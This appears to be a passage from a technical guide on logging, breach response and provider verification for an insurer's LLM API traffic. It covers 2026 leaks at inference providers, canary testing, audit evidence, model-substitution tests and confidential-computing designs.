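A log of every payload can prove exactly what was sent, but it is also a new store of confidential data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes an example at a provider, the Chinese developer MiniMax. MiniMax disclosed that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests into its security logs, including requests marked ZDR (zero data retention). The monitoring had also opened some of the addresses. MiniMax has since deleted the addresses from those logs.

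Many companies buy their logging from a specialist, which sends their data through another outside company. One such specialist is Braintrust, whose product lets companies monitor their AI models. After an intruder got into one of its accounts, Braintrust asked every customer to replace the keys they stored with it, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. It had identified one affected customer by then.

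Opponents in a lawsuit can demand the log too. Once an organisation expects a lawsuit, it may have to keep anything relevant past the deletion date in its own policy. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a claimant can also ask the insurer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which can include logged queries.

Some lawyers may therefore prefer to log as little as possible, which reduces what an opponent can obtain. But Article 5 of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it follows the law, and after a leak, an organisation without a log may have to assume that the provider received everything. It is better to limit the danger by choosing carefully what form the payload takes in the log, who can read it and when the software deletes it.

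### Four ways to store the payload

| What the log keeps | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | What a thief gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | That a call took place, when and by which requested route | What the payload contained | Who was working on what, and when |
| Keyed fingerprints | That a payload contained an exact text the insurer still has | The content of a text that nobody kept | Little more than the metadata, without the key |
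| Redacted copies | The subject and general form of a query | Exactly which private details left | Anything the redaction missed |
| Encrypted full copies | Every word the insurer sent | What happened to those words afterwards | Little without the key, everything with it |

Metadata is the safest of these to hold, but leaking it can still do harm. In November 2025, intruders took data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. The data included some users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, which could help the intruders write convincing phishing emails. OpenAI said the breach exposed no chats, API requests, passwords or keys.

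A fingerprint lets the insurer check for a text without storing it. The simplest kind is a plain hash. Nobody can reverse a hash directly, but a thief can guess a text, hash it and compare the result. Guessing works well for short texts. Suppose the insurer's staff often ask "Does this policy cover [treatment] for [name]?" With 2,000 treatments and 200,000 customers, there are only 400 million possible questions. A good graphics card can try more than a billion a second, so it would find the right one in under half a second.

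A keyed fingerprint prevents this by mixing a long secret number, the key, into the calculation:

fingerprint = HMAC(key, text)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a key with a hash. Without the key, the thief cannot tell whether a guess is right. The insurer must keep the key on a separate system, because someone who steals both the key and the log can check guesses. The insurer can also use a new key each month and destroy old keys when it no longer needs the records they protect.

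Adding one space to a text changes its fingerprint completely, so the software should standardise spaces and line breaks before computing a separate fingerprint for each paragraph and attachment. The insurer could search for every call that included a particular doctor's letter, even if the questions sent with it differed. This search would miss a diagnosis that an adjuster had put in her own words.

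Redacted copies are easier to read, but if the same detector checks outgoing queries and redacts the log, any confidential text it misses in a query goes into the log in full. Redaction can also remove the information needed to warn people. Arghire reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) that most of the Notion chats attackers took from Fireworks could not be attributed to anyone. This made the people who wrote them harder to trace.

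Keeping an encrypted full copy of each payload lets the insurer answer the most questions after a leak. The software can encrypt each copy with a public key, which locks data but cannot unlock it, so an intruder on the logging server could not read old payloads. The matching private key can stay offline, split so that two managers must agree to use it. A court can still order the insurer to unlock the copies.

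The insurer decides to keep metadata and keyed fingerprints for two years and encrypted copies of the payloads for 180 days. At 9,521 external calls a day, it will hold about 1.7 million copies at a time, of which 2,700 will contain confidential text at the detector's middle setting. The claims system already holds most of the same facts, so the copies add little risk as long as they are at least as hard to steal as the data in that system.

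### What the customer's log cannot show

A customer's log records what the customer sent and what the next company told it. In the sample record, the insurer's only evidence that Together AI answered is that the marketplace named it. A log entry reading "ZDR requested" would prove that the insurer had asked for zero data retention, but not that the provider complied.

Customers can therefore be unable to see where their requests go after the first provider. Novita, another inference provider, confirmed in November that it had forwarded some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself. A Novita customer's log would show only that the requests went to Novita. The Hacker News describes a routing service that passed some of its traffic to a resale marketplace without telling any customer. The service says it has stopped doing this.

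The provider's request number is a partial remedy, because the customer can use it to ask the provider where that call went. The answer depends on the provider's records and honesty.

### The Together AI leak

Together AI's *Security event* (2026), posted on 21 November, told customers that some prompts they had sent to its inference service in June and July had leaked. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) summarises the disclosure.

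To test its software, Together AI had collected samples of requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Most were from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says it was authorised to collect them. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

An AI coding agent working on Together AI's public code then published a credential that opened the private repository. The company's automated scan found the credential and staff withdrew it, but someone had already used it to download the samples. That person searched them for passwords and keys to other services and tested the ones they found. Five were canary tokens, fake secrets that the security company Dragos had planted for the research that Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*.

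Together AI says it understands that the samples have since been deleted and has no reason to believe that they spread further. A customer cannot check either statement and should assume that someone still has the text. The company was still reviewing whether the samples contained real credentials or sensitive personal data. It now makes zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts, checks every proposed code change for credentials, and uses credentials that expire sooner or give access to less.

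The delay matters when deciding how long to keep logs. The post appeared 150 days after the first of the four dates and 130 days after the last. A customer that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none from those dates to search. The insurer's 180-day retention period would have been just long enough, since 1 June was 173 days before the post.

### Finding the insurer's affected calls

Suppose the insurer was already running its detector at the middle setting that summer but still let the marketplace choose the provider. It sent all 9,521 of its daily external queries to GLM-5.2, and the marketplace passed a tenth of them to Together AI. About 15 of the 9,521 contained confidential text that the detector had missed.

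A search for calls to Together AI on the four dates returns 3,808 records. About six of them contain confidential text, but the log doesn't show which ones, because the detector marked every record as passed. The two managers therefore unlock the encrypted copies, and the security team runs them through the detector again at its strict setting. The detector flags about 315 calls, including about five of the six. Reading the flagged calls takes one person a little over five hours.

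This work has to stay inside the trusted environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a separate intrusion that July. The company analysed the evidence with a model on its own machines, so the credentials in the evidence did not go to another provider.

Together AI said "primarily", so calls outside the four dates may have leaked too. The log contains about 58,000 calls to Together AI for all of June and July, of which about 92 would be confidential. Reviewing both months the same way would take about 80 hours, so the insurer starts with the four dates. It also sends Together AI the request numbers and asks which calls were in the samples. Until it gets an answer, it assumes that they all were.

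### Replacing credentials

The search for credentials comes before the full review, because a thief can use them immediately. In one of the breaches that Dragos found, the attacker was testing stolen keys within hours. A program can scan all 58,000 payloads for passwords, keys and private links in minutes.

After MiniMax's disclosure, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, sensibly told its customers in November to treat any secret they had sent to the affected models as exposed, even without evidence that anyone had used it.

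For each secret, the insurer creates a replacement, switches its software to it, cancels the old secret and checks what the old secret has been used to access since the day of the call. The passcode in the sample record belongs to the hospital, so the insurer can't cancel it. It has to telephone the hospital, which can close the link and check whether a stranger downloaded the scans.

The insurer should also replace the key it uses to call the provider if the provider may have leaked it. Greig reports that the attackers took access credentials as well as billing information from Fireworks.

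### Judging the harm to people

The insurer next considers what someone could do with each piece of text. That depends on whether the text identifies a person, how sensitive it is and who probably has it.

| What the payload contained | Likely harm | Whom the insurer tells |
|---|---|---|
| A claim number and a question about policy wording | Very little, if outsiders can't look up the number | Nobody outside, but it records the breach |
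| A name and bank account number | Fraud or a convincing fake phone call | The regulator, and the claimant if the risk is high |
| A name, a psychiatric diagnosis and a working passcode | Exposure, blackmail or theft of more records | The regulator and the claimant |

The person who took Together AI's samples seems to have wanted credentials, which makes misuse of a diagnosis somewhat less likely. The risk is still too high to ignore, because that person could have sold or passed on the whole file.

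The customer often has to warn people about a leak at its supplier. According to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026), Uber has been notifying drivers whose licence details attackers stole through Fireworks, and by mid-November it had reported nearly 7,900 affected people in filings with US states.

### Starting the legal clocks

| Law | Who must tell whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
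| GDPR, Article 33 | The processor tells the controller | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The controller tells its regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| GDPR, Article 34 | The controller tells the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay, with no fixed number of hours |
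| DORA | A financial firm tells its regulator about a major incident | Within 4 hours of classing it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware |
| HIPAA | A covered entity tells the patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |

Under the EDPB's guidelines, the insurer, as controller, becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The guidelines allow a short investigation first, but the insurer cannot gain time by putting it off.

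Suppose the marketplace emails the insurer at 9:00 on Monday 23 November to say that Together AI's leak may have affected it. At 15:00, the security team finds the call with the diagnosis and the passcode. It is safer for the insurer to count the 72 hours from 9:00 and report by 9:00 on Thursday 26 November, although it could argue that they began at 15:00.

The report must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the insurer's response, and give a contact. Where possible, it must also give the approximate numbers of people and records affected. Article 33 allows the insurer to supply details in stages, so it can report "about six claimants, possibly more" and correct the figure later. Waiting for Together AI to finish its own review could mean missing the deadline, and if the insurer reports late, it must give reasons.

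The insurer must also keep an internal record of every personal data breach, including those it does not report. It must tell claimants at high risk from a breach directly, in plain language, unless encryption made the data unreadable to the thief or another exception applies. It should tell the claimant with the passcode the same day, because she may need to watch for strangers who know about her treatment.

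The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the 72 hours to 96 and require a report only for high-risk breaches.

Customers shouldn't rely on public posts to start this process. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI, but says some affected providers had not posted anything. OpenRouter emailed the affected customers anyway. At many companies, that email would go to the engineer who opened the account years ago, so the insurer gives the marketplace an address that its security team reads every day.

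### If nobody recorded the route

Suppose the insurer had recorded only the requested route, not the route used. Its log would show that it sent 38,084 queries to GLM-5.2 through the marketplace on the four dates, but not which company answered each one. About 60 of the queries contained confidential text. To look for them using the detector's strict setting, the insurer would have to read 3,152 flagged calls, which would take more than 52 hours, and it would still miss about 12.

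Even a perfect review would leave the insurer with 60 calls and no way to tell which six went to Together AI. It could warn every claimant in those calls, but about 54 of the 60 warnings would go to people whose data was not involved in the leak. If it warned nobody, it would fail the claimants whose data did reach Together AI.

If the insurer had saved the marketplace's request numbers, it could ask the marketplace which provider handled each call, though the reply might not arrive within 72 hours and the marketplace might have deleted its records. Without those numbers, the insurer could give the marketplace only the times of the calls and a model name. The insurer therefore sets its gateway to raise an alert whenever an answer comes back without a provider's name, and to stop sending queries by that route until someone finds out why the name is missing.

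## Testing whether providers keep their promises

The insurer's contract requires its provider to delete prompts, and the insurer logs the prompts it sends. But the insurer can't see what happens on the provider's machines. Evidence about that comes from the provider, auditors, and tests the insurer can run without anyone's permission.

### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who does the checking | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
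|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's statement | Nobody outside the provider | What the provider has promised | Whether the promise is true |
| Questionnaire | Nobody, unless the customer follows up the answers | Details missing from the statement, such as who can read logs | Whether the answers are right |
| Certificate or audit report | An outside auditor whom the provider pays | That the provider had certain controls and, in some reports, that they worked | Products and controls outside the audit |
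| Audit under the contract | The customer or its own auditor | What particular systems held on the day of the visit | Systems the auditor did not see |
| Direct test | The customer | That somebody used information from a particular query | Copies that nobody uses |

The evidence gets stronger down the table, except that an audit is better than a direct test for checking that deletion works. A direct test gives the best proof that something went wrong because it doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation.

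A provider's public statement is weak evidence of how it handles data, but it has some value because the provider may be held to it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about privacy, and a customer can quote a specific promise in court. "We delete API prompts within 30 days" is specific enough to enforce, unlike "we take privacy seriously."

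A questionnaire can get more detail from a provider. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a standard one with more than 200 questions, and many providers answer it once for all their customers. Standard questions tend to be about whether the provider has a policy. The insurer would learn more by asking which systems receive a copy of a prompt, including those used for monitoring and debugging, and how long each one keeps it. A false answer is a breach of contract if the contract makes the answers binding.

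Buyers can also learn from what a provider doesn't publish. In March 2026, *What you're actually connecting to when you deploy OpenClaw* (dstreefkerk, 2026) compared the documents that several model providers publish. Anthropic had a SOC 2 audit report and a data-processing agreement. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, the review found no public audit report, data-processing agreement or list of subprocessors. MiniMax may show such documents to large customers privately, but a buyer who can't get them has nothing to check.

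### What certificates and audit reports cover

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A customer that cares about deletion should look for a report that covers confidentiality, because the confidentiality criteria include disposing of confidential information.

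A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much more useful.

The auditor starts from the company's own description of its system and controls. If the company lists a program that deletes prompts every night, the auditor may inspect its settings and check its records for a sample of nights. But the auditor may never look at a monitoring tool that copies parts of prompts if the company leaves it out of the description. The company can also exclude its suppliers' controls, so a clean report on an inference provider may not cover the cloud company whose machines it uses.

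ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body certifies a company after checking that it assesses its risks, chooses controls, makes someone responsible for them and corrects faults. The 2022 edition lists 93 reference controls, and the company explains in a "statement of applicability" which of them it uses. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks in between. It covers only a stated scope, which might be one product or one office.

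ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does the same for AI management. It covers areas such as assessing how a system could affect people and managing the data used to build it. A company can earn the certificate without anyone testing its models or confirming that customers' prompts stayed out of the training data.

All three are better at finding carelessness than deceit. An auditor who samples access records may notice that a contractor who left in March still had a working login in June, but is less likely to find an engineering team's undisclosed copy of the prompts or an intruder who is copying traffic as it arrives.

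### Searching for a planted phrase

An audit under the contract lets the customer decide what to examine. The insurer could send an invented query containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, wait until the deletion deadline has passed, and have its auditor search for the phrase in the provider's databases, logs, backups and training files.

If the auditor finds the phrase, the provider kept the query. If the auditor doesn't find it, that is good evidence that the systems searched don't hold it, but little evidence about encrypted copies, embeddings and other numerical forms of the text, or machines the provider didn't disclose. Providers resist these searches as they do other inspections, but several customers could share one auditor.

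### How canary testing works

In canary testing, the customer plants a fake secret in a query and waits to see whether anyone uses it. This requires no access to the provider's systems.

1. Create a secret for one query only, such as a long random web address on a server the tester owns or a key to an empty cloud account. Nobody should be able to guess it.
2. Put it in a realistic query about invented people, and record the time, route, model and privacy setting.
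3. Send the query once, with web search and other tools turned off so that the model has no legitimate reason to open the link.
4. Watch for anyone who opens the link or tries the key.
5. When someone does, look up the query that carried it.

The tester should also create some secrets and never send them. If anyone visits one of those, the leak is in the tester's own systems.

When someone visits a link, the tester learns which query leaked but not which company along the route leaked it. To narrow that down, the tester can send similar queries by different routes. If links sent to one developer's models get visitors no matter which router carried them, that developer is the most likely source.

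Different kinds of bait detect different kinds of access. Automated scanners open links, and a thief who wants computing power tries cloud keys, but neither bait would reveal an employee who reads medical letters out of curiosity.

### The Dragos study

The largest published canary test of AI providers came out on 19 November 2026. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained secrets that appeared in no other request. The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes between customer and model.

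Dragos sells security software, threat intelligence and consulting, mainly to operators of factories, power grids and other industrial systems. It benefits from the publicity, but its account is not the only evidence, because several providers have since confirmed incidents of their own.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest, the attacker took all of the couple of hundred bait cloud keys that the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The providers were also handling real requests, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

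In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked zero data retention (ZDR). That doesn't prove the providers stored them, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the server is processing it, before the provider deletes it.

The Hacker News adds that one attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once. A customer that splits its queries between two providers may therefore be less protected than it expects, because the same person could be reading both halves.

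**Resellers.** On one marketplace that gives each request to the cheapest seller, sellers turned on logging and read what customers sent, without needing to break in. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the researchers' servers with them. Dragos has not named the marketplace.

A Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". The same systems fetched links from prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so those prompts had also reached the lab.

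One link turned up in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Separately, someone tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only those in prompts sent to that lab's models.

Long delays also occurred outside China. The researchers included one link in a single request to a large American provider's search service, and the provider was still visiting that link more than two months later. Search services normally open links, but nothing in the request required a visit so long afterwards.

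The Hacker News reports that the route tracing found several hundred unidentified systems, whereas McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, writes that several hundred routes ran through a single system that nobody could identify. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys. On either account, researchers who set out to trace these connections could not identify hundreds of routes or systems, so an ordinary customer has little chance of doing so.

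The study shows that all three kinds of leak happen and that providers can miss a breach for months. It can't show what share of providers leak, because the published accounts don't give the number of providers tested and the researchers could count only leaks that led someone to use the bait. The prompts were also unusually attractive to thieves, since every one contained a secret.

### How OpenRouter responded

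OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The 125 include endpoints that OpenRouter removed only as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of leaks.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Cornelißen points out in *Dragos* (2026) that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these providers are the three that attackers broke into. A customer who got no email from OpenRouter therefore has to trust its judgement about who was affected.

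OpenRouter plans to run its own canary tests continually and to check whether providers forward requests to other companies. It will ask for "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint. The testing could help customers a great deal, because a marketplace can test hundreds of endpoints more cheaply than each customer could. OpenRouter has not said what the validation will involve. If it is only a new statement from the provider, customers will again have only the kind of evidence in the top row of the table.

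Phala, another inference provider, publicly reported a breach much like those in the study. It said an attacker had taken over a server running without its full protections and could read requests as the server processed them. According to Cornelißen, the breach affected requests sent to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November. Customers with ZDR turned on would still have been exposed.

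### How MiniMax responded

Moore's article did not name the Chinese lab. Reuters reported on 26 November that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that Dragos itself identified the lab.

OpenRouter had already warned its users by email that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax's models. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that visitors opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

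On 24 November, MiniMax attributed the visits to its security monitor, which opened links to look for threats. MiniMax said the monitor had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and that the company had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has turned the monitor off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed.

The explanation fits part of the evidence. Security software does open links automatically, and a scheduled scan would produce visits at regular intervals. But accepting this explanation also means accepting the main point against MiniMax, because a web address in a prompt is part of the prompt, and a private download link may be the most sensitive part.

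The News International notes that MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu message or on the attempts to download code. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link that appeared on Feishu, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. A more innocent possibility is that an employee investigating Dragos's complaint found the link in the security log that MiniMax admits it kept. In either case, somebody could still retrieve the link 24 days after the request.

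The link fetching stopped on 22 October, a month before MiniMax explained it. Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax.

### What a clean result would mean

Suppose the insurer sends 300 canaries to its provider and nobody touches any of them. If each canary had the same chance p of being stolen and used, and each was independent of the others, the probability of no hits would be:

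(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 0.0099. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of detectable misuse is below about 1%. (The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of canaries gives the same answer.)

That is a limit on misuse the test could detect, which is different from exposure. A stranger might read a canary without using it. If u is the share of exposed secrets that someone eventually uses, then:

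highest plausible exposure ≈ 3 ÷ (number of canaries × u)

| Share of exposed secrets that someone uses | Limit from 300 canaries | Limit from 7,500 canaries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 | No useful limit | 4% |

If a provider exposed 10% of queries and strangers used a tenth of the exposed secrets, a test with 300 canaries would still have about a 5% chance of detecting nothing.

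Nobody knows u, and it depends on the bait. In the largest Dragos breach it was presumably close to 1, since the researchers could tell that the thief had taken every key only if the thief tried them all or the provider confirmed it. A tenth therefore looks too low for cloud keys, but it may be far too high for an invented diagnosis, because a stranger can do little with one that the tester would notice.

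The assumption that each canary is stolen independently is a bigger problem. In late October, the attacker took everything Dragos sent during a few short periods. When theft happens in bursts, 300 canaries sent in the same minute are little better than one, because the attacker gets either all of them or none.

Suppose an intruder copies everything that a provider receives during four separate hours in a 90-day period, and uses every secret he finds. Four hours out of 2,160 is about 0.19% of the time. If the insurer sends its 300 canaries in one burst at a random moment, it has about a 0.2% chance of catching him. If it sends them at 300 random moments spread over the 90 days, the chance is:

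1 − (1 − 4 ÷ 2,160)³⁰⁰ ≈ 43%

If the intruder uses only a tenth of the secrets, the chance falls to about 5%. He would collect about 1,600 of the insurer's real queries in those four hours if its 9,521 daily queries were spread evenly over the day.

The insurer should therefore send canaries at random times every day for as long as it uses the provider. It also has to keep watching long after it sends them. A guide to testing AI privacy published earlier in 2026 suggested watching for three days, but some visits to MiniMax's links came after five days. Watching for three months would have caught everything described here.

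A tester who sees a hit can skip this arithmetic. Nobody can guess a long random address, so a single visit proves that the address escaped, provided the tester's own systems did not leak it.

### What canaries cannot show

A canary works only if someone acts on it, for example by opening a planted link. A provider could store every prompt forever, or one of its employees could read every prompt for a year, without triggering it. A government could also obtain the records, or the provider could study them to learn about a customer's business, without being detected.

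Training is nearly as hard to detect. The tester can plant an unusual sentence and later ask the provider's next model to complete it. If the model completes it correctly, the sentence was very likely in its training data. But models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in training, so a model that fails may still have trained on the sentence.

People can also learn to avoid canaries. A cautious thief leaves a suspicious key alone, and a provider that recognises a test account can treat it better than other accounts. The insurer should therefore send canaries from its normal account, in queries that look like real claims. But it can't make every query look risky to steal from, and thieves will learn from published studies what to look for.

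A hit doesn't always mean theft, since a malware scanner may open a link, as MiniMax says its monitor did. The customer should ask the provider for an explanation before accusing anyone, then check whether it accounts for the timing, the location and what the visitor did next.

### Is the provider running the model it names?

A provider can also break its promises by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, or a compressed version that needs less memory. Customers can test for this using only the model's answers. Asking the model its name is unreliable, because models often give the wrong one and a provider can choose the name a model gives.

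Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a better method in *Model Equality Testing*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The tester runs the genuine open-weight model on trusted machines, sends the same prompts to the provider, and collects several answers from each. A program then scores how alike each pair of answers is, character by character, and calculates:

difference = average similarity within the genuine answers + average similarity within the provider's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

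If both groups of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To find how far chance alone could move the result from zero, the program shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates it each time. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model 77% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied their test to 31 endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by the weights that Meta had released. Compression or a different software setting can also change the answers, so the mismatches don't prove that the providers cheated. But a customer who chose one of those endpoints after testing the original model was getting something different from what they had tested.

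A dishonest provider can make the test much less effective by cheating only some of the time. If it swaps in a cheaper model for a fraction f of queries, the difference the test measures shrinks to f² of its full size, so cheating on a tenth of queries leaves only a hundredth of the difference. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based only on text have difficulty detecting this tactic, and also lightly compressed models. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each word works better, but many providers don't release them.

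For a proprietary model, the tester can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with unofficial resellers. It identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three in depth. In about 46% of the identity checks, the model did not match its advertised name.

Model makers also have a reason to test providers, since customers may blame them when a provider runs their model badly. In 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI began publishing comparisons of how reliably its Kimi K2 model calls tools when run by different providers.

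A provider can pass all these tests and still mishandle data. Novita forwarded some of its customers' requests to MiniMax, a company those customers had not chosen. An identity test would not have detected this, because the answers came from a genuine MiniMax model on MiniMax's own service.

### The insurer's tests

The insurer's security team starts with the provider's SOC 2 Type II report, which covers security and confidentiality for the 12 months to June 2026. The report includes the API but excludes the cloud host, and none of the listed controls mentions ZDR. The team asks the provider to add ZDR to next year's audit and to describe in writing every system that touches a prompt. The provider agrees to write the description, which lists a debugging tool that the sales staff had not mentioned. The tool keeps failed requests for two days, in breach of the contract, and the provider turns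 it off.

Over the next 90 days, the team sends 300 invented claims at random times from the insurer's normal account. Half contain a private link, and half contain a key to an empty cloud account. The team creates another 30 of these secrets but never sends them. It then watches for another 90 days, and nobody uses any of the 330 secrets.

The claims director had calculated that sending a query whose exposure would cost 5,000 euros is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 2,500. The canary results support an upper limit of 1 in 100 if thieves use everything they take, or 1 in 10 if they use only a tenth of it. To lower the limit to 1 in 2,500, the team would need 7,500 clean canaries under the first assumption and 75,000 under the second, which is 833 a day for 90 days. Even then, the result would apply only to those 90 days.

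She raises the number of canaries to 20 a day, makes the testing permanent, and gives an instruction to stop all traffic to the provider if it cannot explain a hit within a day. The 9,700 harmless queries still go to the provider. The 300 confidential ones stay on the local model because the tests, although they have found no reason to distrust the provider, cannot show that the risk is low enough.

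## Hardware and encryption that keep the provider from reading queries

The insurer's tests could catch a provider misusing a query but not prevent it. Some providers now run models in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the machine's operator from reading the data inside it. Before sending a query, the customer can check an attestation, a signed hardware report of which code is running there. Unlike an audit report, which covers controls over a past period, an attestation describes the machine about to receive the query.

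### How a query reaches a protected model

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software on a shared server. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The customer's software asks for an attestation and sends a random number that it has never used before. The processor returns a report with the measurement, the random number and the protected machine's public encryption key. It signs the report with a secret that the chip maker built into the hardware.
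3. The customer's software checks the report. A valid signature shows that the chip is genuine, and the random number shows that the report is new. The measurement should match one that the customer or an auditor computed from published source code.
4. The customer's software and the protected machine agree on a secret key for the session.
5. The customer encrypts the payload with that key. The provider's other machines carry the payload but cannot read it. The protected machine decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

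The report has to include the machine's encryption key. Otherwise, the operator could receive the customer's text on one machine while showing them a genuine report from another.

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the customer has to check the GPU as well as the main processor. Biderman and colleagues used Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode, with an AMD processor that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Data is encrypted when it moves between the two chips, but the model processes unencrypted text inside them, so it gives the same answers as it would without protection.

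### Whom the customer still has to trust

The chip maker can undermine the scheme, because its keys authenticate every report. If it made a mistake in its firmware, or someone stole its signing keys, a false report could look genuine.

The customer also depends on the people who wrote the code. Xie and colleagues write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so a program that copies every prompt to a third party also has a valid measurement. The measurement is useful only if someone competent has read the source code and can rebuild the program from it with the same hash.

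The insurer should also check the report, using a program that runs on its own machines and sends nothing if a check fails. If the provider's own website checks the report and displays a green tick, the insurer is trusting the provider again.

### Four designs and their costs

| Design | Whom it is meant to keep out | Measured cost | Who can still read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's local-to-cloud chat | The cloud company running the model | 2 to 6 seconds per chat, then under 1% for a large model | Nobody, if the hardware and software are sound |
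| AEGIS | The router's operator | About 6 milliseconds per request | The model's provider |
| TrustedARI | The router's operator | 0.19 seconds and 0.58 MB per query | The model's provider |
| Talaria | The cloud company running the model | Less delay than other protected designs in its tests | Nobody, if the cloud company follows the procedure |

Biderman and colleagues published Stanford's chat prototype in May 2025. Checking the processor and GPU takes two to six seconds at the start of each chat. If the insurer opened a new chat for each of its 300 confidential queries a day, its staff would wait a total of 10 to 30 minutes.

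After that, the slowdown depends on the size of the model, because the chips encrypt the data they exchange and a small model spends a larger share of its time on those exchanges. When the server handled 4 to 16 requests together, a 3-billion-parameter model ran about 28.5% slower and an 8-billion-parameter model about 4.6% slower. With a 32-billion-parameter model and long inputs, the added delay was below 1%. The slowdown grew when the server handled 32 or more requests together. The code has not had a security audit.

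In **AEGIS**, a router design published by Xie and colleagues in June 2026, only the part that carries requests and answers runs inside an enclave. Logins, account selection and billing stay outside and never receive the text. The attested code also fixes the list of permitted destinations, so the operator cannot send a query anywhere else.

The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to review. To test whether AI could help with the review, the researchers planted ten violations of the security rules in the code. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

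**TrustedARI**, by Li and colleagues, protects queries from the router without an enclave. It uses multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. For example, one party can hold a random number and another the difference between that number and a secret. Neither number reveals the secret alone, but the two together do.

In TrustedARI, the customer and the router jointly build one encrypted request from the customer's prompt and the router's access key for the model. The router never sees the prompt, and the customer never sees the key. Only the customer can decrypt the answer. The customer then gives the router a mathematical proof of how many tokens to bill, without revealing anything else about the answer.

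Building the request this way adds 0.19 seconds, or about 14%, to the computation time. Setting up the connection takes 39% less communication than with an earlier three-party method. The model's provider doesn't have to change anything.

AEGIS and TrustedARI both assume that the model's provider is honest and give it the full text. They would have helped the insurer when it bought through a marketplace, but add little now that it has a direct contract.

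### How Talaria splits a model

A provider that sells access to a proprietary model needs to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret. Running a full copy of the model in a separate protected machine for each customer would also take far too much memory. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, which handles the customer's text in a protected machine and uses ordinary cloud GPUs for the large multiplications that need the weights.

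The protected machine hides its numbers from the GPUs by adding a random mask. If E stands for the numbers that represent the text, M for the mask and W for the weights, the GPUs receive E + M and return:

(E + M) × W = EW + MW

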